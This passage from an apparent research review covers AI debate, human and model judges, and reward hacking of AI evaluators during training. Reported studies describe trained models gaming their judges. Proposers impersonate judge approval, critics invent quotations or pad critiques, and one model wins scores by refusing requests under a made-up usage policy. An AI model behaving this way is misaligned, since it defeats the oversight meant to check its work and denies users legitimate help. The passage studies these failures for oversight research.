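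The judges also differed in whether they checked the critic's claims themselves or treated them as testimony and merely summarised them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies, 31% of full debates and 16% of cases with a single critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the corresponding figures were 67%, 53% and 25%.

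In these two pairs, adding a critic made the judge check less. A weak critic and a judge that failed to check always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which of them prevented a gain, or whether either alone would be enough to prevent one. The rule is a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs. It suggests that before adopting debate, developers could measure the critic and the judge separately on labelled examples, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.

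Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairs that gained, verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after a single critique 94–99% of the time. A developer who only needs to judge one output can therefore ask for an answer, have a critic examine it once, and give the judge the answer and the critique. The proposer then never has to answer the critic, which removes most of what distinguishes a debate from a review.

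### An adversary or a second evaluator

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected, in a public discussion of the results, that a critic that is free to agree is not an adversary. To this researcher, the setup looked like a "scaffolded grader", meaning an evaluator with some extra components. Debate is supposed to work even when one side argues for a falsehood, and an experiment in which neither side has to do so doesn't test that.

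Elasky and Nakasako agreed that their format was collaborative. They had let the critic choose its position so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they planned to train models on both this format and the opposed one.

Their results also support the objection in another way. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own. A developer could have dropped the judge, used the critic as an independent evaluator, and done about as well. The reason to keep the judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but nobody had instructed or trained these critics to mislead.

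There is also some evidence that the judges would have followed a misleading critic. In a later analysis, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic probably makes its mistakes on harder problems, so part of the drop would have happened anyway. The researchers still concluded that the judges were probably accepting the critic's view without checking it much of the time, although they had been instructed to verify it. This seems to conflict with the transcript review, in which the same judge did its own working in 98% of the correct verdicts it reached after a debate. But the review covered only correct verdicts, and a judge can evidently do its own working and still be swayed by the critic.

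In the same discussion, macro-F1 was questioned because it can favour a judge that gives the two verdicts in more equal numbers, even if the judge is guessing. For the larger Qwen pair, this effect amounted to about one point. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairs and barely changed in the other two.

A more serious qualification comes from three sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems that the team added in June 2026. Debate again beat consultancy, by 15.5 points of macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pair, 6.4 for gpt-oss and 3.4 for the smaller Qwen pair. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the proposer's defence had misled all three judges. Compared with a judge that read only the answer, debate scored 4.9 points higher for the larger Qwen pair, 0.4 lower for gpt-oss and 5.0 lower for the smaller Qwen pair. On these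 problems, much of the apparent benefit of an opponent came from undoing the harm of a one-sided argument, which a developer can avoid by not showing the judge any argument.

### People as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people's judgement in five experiments with 507 participants in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned the flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the flights were not viable.

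Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read three rounds of argument and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement, using at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancies, one copy defended an assigned statement and answered the participant's questions. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

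In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups differed less in final accuracy (8.8 points) than in how much their accuracy changed (18.8 points), because the debate group happened to start lower. At the end, 53 of the 92 people in the debate group were right, which is not clearly better than a coin toss.

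The evidence becomes stronger with two further groups. They read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before going on to discuss it with others:

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
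| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Across the three debate groups combined, the share of people who answered correctly rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After the debate, 58 people switched to the correct answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate than the 16 points found in the main experiment. The gain is still modest, since 56% of the people who had started with a false general belief still chose the false statement after the main debate.

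Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. People who have heard only one side may be unable to notice what it leaves out.

After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the sample that Carro and colleagues used for this test. This suggests giving more weight to confident votes. Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three, although the jurors never met. Simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3%, the best result in the study.

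The weighting accounts for little of this benefit, since it raised the number of correct juries only from 45 to 47. Most of the benefit comes from combining votes. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the juries achieved. Discussion among the people after the debate added nothing measurable, much as discussion among models often adds little.

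### Why model judges gained less than people

The same debates gave mixed results when models judged them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of three other leading models changed by three points or less.

Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts from their training, so debate could teach them little and could lower their accuracy, whereas people began near 50% accuracy. This would also explain why model judges gained so much from debates about stories they had not read, since they could not work out what happened in them from general knowledge.

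To put the models in a position more like people's, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold the false general belief. Overall accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Debate raised it by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The result therefore partly measures how each model balances the two instructions, a conflict that a person who is wrong about supersonic aircraft doesn't face.

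### Rhetoric, speaking order and what judges notice

A debate judge can respond to presentation instead of evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two model debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and 369 people who had not read the stories each judged one debate. In most debates, one side's arguments used a technique intended to exploit a known bias:

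- repeating and building on information introduced early, so that it anchors later judgements;
- adding length;
- using fallacies such as a false dilemma;
- using technical or legal jargon.

Liu and colleagues applied each of the four techniques to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others. On average, a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The individual estimates ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

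This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway people who judge debates, but two features of the design limit what it shows about debate as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the figure applies to techniques selected for their promise. More importantly, they rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not do its job of pointing out that an argument was a false dilemma or that the jargon meant nothing.

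An opponent might have helped by pointing out the manipulation to participants who missed it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others, though they may simply have been more careful readers. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were also right more often, 77% of the time compared with 46%.

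Speaking order had a larger apparent effect. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the two easier ones. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and preparing each debate in both orders.

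The study had no comparison group that judged without a debate or after a consultancy, so it can't show that debate fails to help. It does show that a debate's verdict can depend on how skilled the debaters are at persuasion. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, so training may increase that dependence.

The debaters in all of these studies argued in ordinary prose instead of splitting their claims into parts, so the mathematical guarantees for structured debate do not apply. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser format.

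### Conflicts that remain

Hidden information and the choice of baseline explain much, but not all, of the disagreement between these studies. People who judged debates about science fiction stories they had not read were right 84% and 88% of the time. Judges of Liu and colleagues' detective debates had not read the story either, but were right only about half the time. One likely reason is that the debaters could not show them verified quotations. Another is that the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Michael and colleagues also used a small group of judges who took part repeatedly, could question the debaters and learned the right answer after each debate, while Liu and colleagues' participants read one fixed transcript after a practice round. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

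GPT-4 gained nothing from debate in 2023, but Khan and colleagues later found that debate with GPT-4 Turbo, on the same kind of story, gave human judges a gain of 12 points over consultancy. The reason for this difference is also unclear. Khan and colleagues used a stronger model and selected for persuasive arguments, and either could explain it.

The two studies by Elasky and Nakasako's team are harder to reconcile. The worst results in February came from debates between two proposers, a format the team then dropped. But the February study also tested debates in which a critic challenged a single answer, and on the visual puzzles GPT-5-nano was right 72.6% of the time after these debates and 78.0% after consultancy. Selecting the best of four speeches reversed that order. The May study used stronger models, harder tasks and macro-F1 as its measure. Faulty answer keys may also have added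 noise to earlier work. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 programming tasks they started from, and ambiguous instructions in 208.

Findings also differ on how the judge's ability matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues ran debates on questions that invite common misconceptions, and judges with greater general capability did better. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's ability to solve the task did not predict whether debate would help it. These findings are compatible, because a capable judge can be accurate after a debate that didn't help it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the gap between debaters and judge is intermediate, so that the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. The results from their human participants fit this only if the gap between people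 and Claude Opus 4.5 is intermediate, and the study has no measure of the gap that covers both people and models.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the experiments built around debate do not generalise to other ways of supervising stronger systems. For example, comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of an opponent, but few developers would choose consultancy. A developer deciding between debate and an independent evaluator needs to know how each compares with a capable model that reads the answer alone.

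## Which scheme holds up when models are trained against it

In most of the experiments so far, the models had no opportunity to learn which answers a judge lets through. Training provides that opportunity.

### How a good evaluator becomes a bad reward

Take the evaluator from the earlier example, which passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. When a model is right 60% of the time, the evaluator passes 62% of its outputs. Now suppose a developer uses these verdicts as the training reward. The model's mistakes become more plausible, so that the evaluator passes half of them instead of a fifth, and the model's accuracy falls to 55%. The pass rate rises to

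0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72.

Correcting this figure with the old error rates makes the estimate even less accurate, since (0.72 − 0.2)/0.7 is about 0.74. The developer would report that the model had improved from 60% to 74% when it had actually dropped to 55%.

The evaluator has not changed and would still pass only 20% of the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different mistakes. On a hard problem, the model may produce a convincing wrong answer far more often than a right one, and both earn the same reward.

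A way of fooling the judge may also work on many questions, whereas a mathematical method works on few. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they cut their training data to a fifth. Rewards on new problems fell more for models trained with an answer key than for models trained with a judge.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the difference between the pass rate and the true accuracy p as

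pass rate − p = (1 − p)·FPR − p·(1 − TPR).

In the example it grows from 2 points to 17. It cannot exceed 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little by fooling the judge. The danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

Zhou tested this on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model had to answer in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method to reward correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The formula's other prediction also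 held. When the model could reason step by step, and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was only about nine points.

A model that judges itself is not an independent evaluator, but other judges also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained against its own judgments. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, accepted 57% of them before the model's training and 77% after. For a panel of models from three families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, the rate rose from 44% to 55%.

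### How far training can fool a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against separate judges that stayed unchanged. The judges saw the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows what happened to the smallest model, which began with an accuracy of 33%. (The number in each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

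| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Training a larger model against the best of these judges produced a result close to the imaginary case above. The judge went from accepting 22% of the model's wrong answers to accepting 54%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 61%. The same training with an answer key as the reward raised the model's accuracy by about five points, so the judge's errors had kept it from improving when it could have.

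The mistakes the judge accepted look ordinary. For example, in one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote that they add up to 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang's results suggest that it depends instead on the quality of the judge itself. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, and in two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was fooled sooner. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one used a judge smaller than the model. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters also show that size does not guarantee that a judge will be hard to fool.

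Judges that reason before they answer are harder to fool, though training against them can produce stranger results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. When models were trained against judges that gave only a score, their rewards rose while their gold-standard scores fell. Models trained against judges that reasoned first received very high gold-standard scores.

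They did so by fooling it. One model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and add an assessment approving of the refusal. In the creative writing part of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard on ordinary outputs, so that agreement, the usual measure of an evaluator, did not predict how it would work as a reward.

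In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for strong evaluators. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another model checking each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the evaluator had just begun to credit and measured the share of those credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, so the difference between the two evaluators was much larger under training than in ordinary use.

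Both evaluators made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The strong evaluator also couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

Programs that check answers also have this weakness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on an exact checker with training on degraded versions of it. Training on a version that erred towards accepting answers reduced the true reward in every repeated run.

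### Adding an opponent during training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by four points, whereas an earlier attempt by another researcher to train debaters had shown no clear gain. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

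Kenton and colleagues measured exactly that. Their model was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing when it tried them itself. The model began slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker judge was supervising a stronger model. They compared four sources of reward:

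- *A:* the judge reads the proposer's solution alone, as an independent evaluator would.
- *AB:* a critic attacks the solution before the judge votes.
- *ABA:* the proposer also replies to the critic.
- *Answer key:* a program checks the final answer, which gives a rough upper limit for the others.

To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and TN be the numbers of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections. Then

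MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example that opened this section, training lowers the evaluator's MCC from 0.71 to 0.44.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
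|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% | Accuracy and the judge's MCC fall, while the reward rises |
| Judge and critic (AB) | 74.7% | Accuracy holds, and the MCC stays stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure comes from a single run.

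They consider the stability after the peak more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has started to fall. But a developer who can label a sample of outputs at regular intervals could stop the lone-judge training near its peak and end up only about two points below debate.

The peak may also be detectable without labels. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converged as the model learned what the rubric required. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 training steps of when the stronger models rated the answers highest. Kenton and colleagues did not try this method.

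### What the models learned to write

The lone proposer learned to add comments to its solutions as if the judge, or a critic that did not exist in this version, had already approved them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

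With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the impersonation, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The judge kept working through the solution step by step. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly how the critic had this effect. Impersonation is conspicuous enough that a developer might be able to filter it out, which would make a stronger baseline than the one debate beat.

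They also tried two other remedies without an opponent. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, on the theory that an incorrect solution would look worse beside a correct one. The model hacked this judge faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary lone judge and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

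To check whether training went in cycles, as Irving and colleagues had feared, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer during the first 40%. After that the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training brought the proposer's accuracy back to about its usual peak with or without a critic, though the judge again stayed more reliable with one. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one told to deceive.

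### A weaker judge and a second reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably could no longer solve the problems itself. This is closer to the situation for which Irving and colleagues designed debate.

The lone proposer hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly reached the level that the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone. The reply had not helped the ordinary judge.

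Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic in turn. The extra turn still helped, as the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply. One explanation is that a bluff is less effective when the other side can answer it, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

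### Critics hack the judge too

The favourable results depend on a limit on critique length, which Kenton and colleagues added after early failures. Without it, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now expect this outcome unless developers restrict the players.

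They limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for exceeding the limit, but let it reason privately at any length. All three limits worked about equally well for the proposer's accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Although the limit protects the judge, a short one can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake, so debate may miss some of the errors it is supposed to expose.

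Training led to the same behaviour whether the critic was told to confirm correct solutions or to attack them. The critic often conceded early on but rarely did later. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues answer that the critic's honesty matters little, because a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They liken the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is just. Their position is reasonable as long as false accusations hurt right answers less than true accusations hurt wrong ones. The collapse without word limits shows that this condition can fail.

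The critic may also be able to tell whether a solution is right without being able to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. Critics trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but those trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too erratic for the critics to learn from, or it may have stuck too closely to its first impression. In either case, the judge kept critics from being fully rewarded for recognizing the correct verdict.

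Training with a critic was also slower. To keep the two players stable, the researchers had to cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter. Only half of each batch trained the proposer. Giving each player its own model would stop them from interfering with each other but double the memory needed.

### How answers can improve while the judge gets worse

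At about the same time, a second team trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both players and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose under every source of reward. It rose more with debate than with the judge alone, and less than with an answer key, as the team had predicted. With a stronger judge that could already classify the solutions almost perfectly, the methods no longer differed clearly.

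In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution was correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

Worse verdicts can still produce better answers because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and needs only a difference in their rewards. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns, on average, six times the reward of a wrong one. If the attacks pushed both figures to zero, every answer would get the same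 reward and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

These results come from one run per condition, and the team had spent more effort improving the debate instructions than the lone proposer's. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the team had held it back by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. The model had more to learn on Kenton and colleagues' harder problems, where the critic's unrestricted attacks were enough to destroy the proposer's accuracy.

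The second team suggested penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but tested neither idea in these runs. Kenton and colleagues' results with a reply turn give some support to letting the proposer answer, at least when the judge is weak.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training two players against each other is expensive and unstable, so it matters whether a critic given instructions but no training is good enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 by selecting among outputs instead of training on them. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller judge scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions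 and the critic submitted the most damaging of m critiques.

With n = 1, the proposer submits an ordinary answer. Larger values imitate stronger training, because they shift its choice towards whatever the judge likes. If the 50 solutions have different scores, the one in place k from the bottom is the choice with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution's probability is therefore 2% when n is 1, and about 18% when n is 10.

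On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the proposer's answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selection improved accuracy by 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most damaging critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than choosing critiques at random, and an untrained critic accounted for nearly all the benefit.

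Another reply from the proposer helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. When the proposer instead got as many extra thinking tokens as the debate had used, it did worse than the debate on programs and puzzles but better on proofs.

This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that critics without training did no better than the lone judge, or did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both results could be right, because selecting the best of ten answers applies much weaker pressure than a full training run. A proposer that trains for long enough can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, and can adopt habits that its original outputs almost never contain, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment's method cannot produce those habits or a trick that carries over from one problem to the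 next. Its main tests also covered only 28 problems, and neither the debaters nor the judge could reason before responding.

### Training a debate that splits claims into parts

All of these debates were in ordinary prose. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) instead tried to train the prover-estimator protocol, in which the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and the critic assigns each a probability. They used small Llama models and reading questions about long stories. A stronger model decided whether the final subclaim was true.

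The critic's penalty on each subclaim was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so a critic that always gave a probability of 50% would receive a penalty of 0.25 every time. The penalties fluctuated throughout training and did not steadily improve. In a sample debate, the critic's estimates stayed near 50% even though it had access to the story. The proposer's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the proposer's average reward remained negative or near zero.

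Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn in practice from an incentive that rewards honesty in theory. Their experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how general it is. The proposer's behaviour hardly changed, and in the main run it was updated only every fifth iteration, about 20 times in all. The judgements on final subclaims were noisy, and the debates were too shallow to contain the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is designed to prevent. The protocol can't work if the model can't split a claim sensibly, so the experiment is mainly evidence that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters need preparation before they can use it. Guan and Hou propose teaching the critic to estimate probabilities before training it against the proposer.

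### An opponent or a better evaluator

The lone judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a fairly weak form of independent evaluation, and a developer could improve it without adding an opponent.

Zhou found that a judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the solution as part of its check. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. When the judge that committed first supplied the reward, the rate of accepted wrong answers stayed at zero throughout training.

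Having the judge commit to an answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that it can compare with its own. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the relevant problems once it was allowed to reason, because the difficulty lay in the format imposed on the proposer. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve only two thirds of its problems, so it would have rejected many right answers to the rest. Committing first helps little on tasks that no available judge can solve, which are the tasks debate is meant for.

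Another option is to let the judge learn. In a new version of Irving and colleagues' image experiment, the researchers divided each picture into 36 squares, and the judge saw only four. Either a consultant named the object and chose all four squares, or two opponents took turns choosing them. Against a judge that stayed unchanged, the consultant's answers became 3 to 23 points less accurate, depending on the set of images, as it got better at choosing squares. With an opponent, accuracy held roughly steady. But debate was never more than three points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares, which needs no skilled players.

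When the researchers trained the judge on the squares that the players actually chose, the advantage of debate disappeared. On handwritten digits, for example, the consultant was right 94.4% of the time and the best debate scored 94.1%. So in this setting, the opponent had mainly kept the proposer away from unusual inputs that the judge misread, and the trained judge had learned to read them. The result may not carry over to verbal arguments, which can include reasoning that the judge would otherwise have to do itself. Training the judge also required the correct label for every image.

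When labels are scarce, developers can still check some outputs during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that uses these checks to adjust the direction of training. In simple simulated decision problems, the method reduced reward hacking and made more answers correct. Developers can also retrain the evaluator on fresh human judgements. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining slows the divergence between reward and true quality, but each round helps less than the one before.

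Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working longer than these remedies, because the critic is the same model as the proposer and improves with it, while a fixed judge falls further behind. As the critic improves, it could also get better at misleading the judge, and a word limit that keeps today's critic from doing so may not stop a more capable one. Their main experiment used one model and one judge, so it doesn't show which effect would grow faster.

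## How independent an evaluator can be when it is itself a model

An evaluator that did not produce an output and gains nothing from the score can still pass the mistakes that the proposer made. "Independent" can refer to several properties:

- *No stake in the score:* the evaluator's reward does not depend on its verdict.
- *No sight of the work's production:* it sees the output, but not the conversation or reasoning that led to it.
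- *Different weights or training:* it is not a copy of the model it judges, and may come from another developer.
- *Different errors:* it is no more likely to miss a fault because the other model missed it.

Developers can choose an evaluator's reward, context and model, but they can only find out which errors it makes by measuring them.

### What the evaluator knows about the stakes and the work

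A model's verdicts may depend on their consequences for another model, even when the judge itself has nothing to gain. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models label the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, and changed only a sentence about the consequences for the model being judged. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe when the instructions mentioned no consequences, but only 23.3% when they said high scores would lead to the judged model's deployment. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in its written reasoning. The judges usually flagged fewer good responses too, so part of the effect was a general drop in unsafe labels. Developers can avoid the effect by leaving the consequences out of the instructions.

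Seeing how the work was produced can also bias an evaluator. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, presenting the action as the model's own made the model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

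The bias mostly raised the ratings of bad work. In fresh conversations, a working code change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. The figure fell to 92% when the change was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model rated it in the same response. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias was much weaker when the earlier turn contained another model's work, so developers who test a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of outputs may overestimate how well it judges its own work.

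### Why different errors matter most

A fresh conversation removes these influences even when the evaluator is a copy of the proposer, but the copy still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, and 4% of faults get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get past both. Testing each evaluator separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same error rate in both cases.

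Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the evaluators' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two evaluators each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 12% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second evaluator catches no errors that the first missed.

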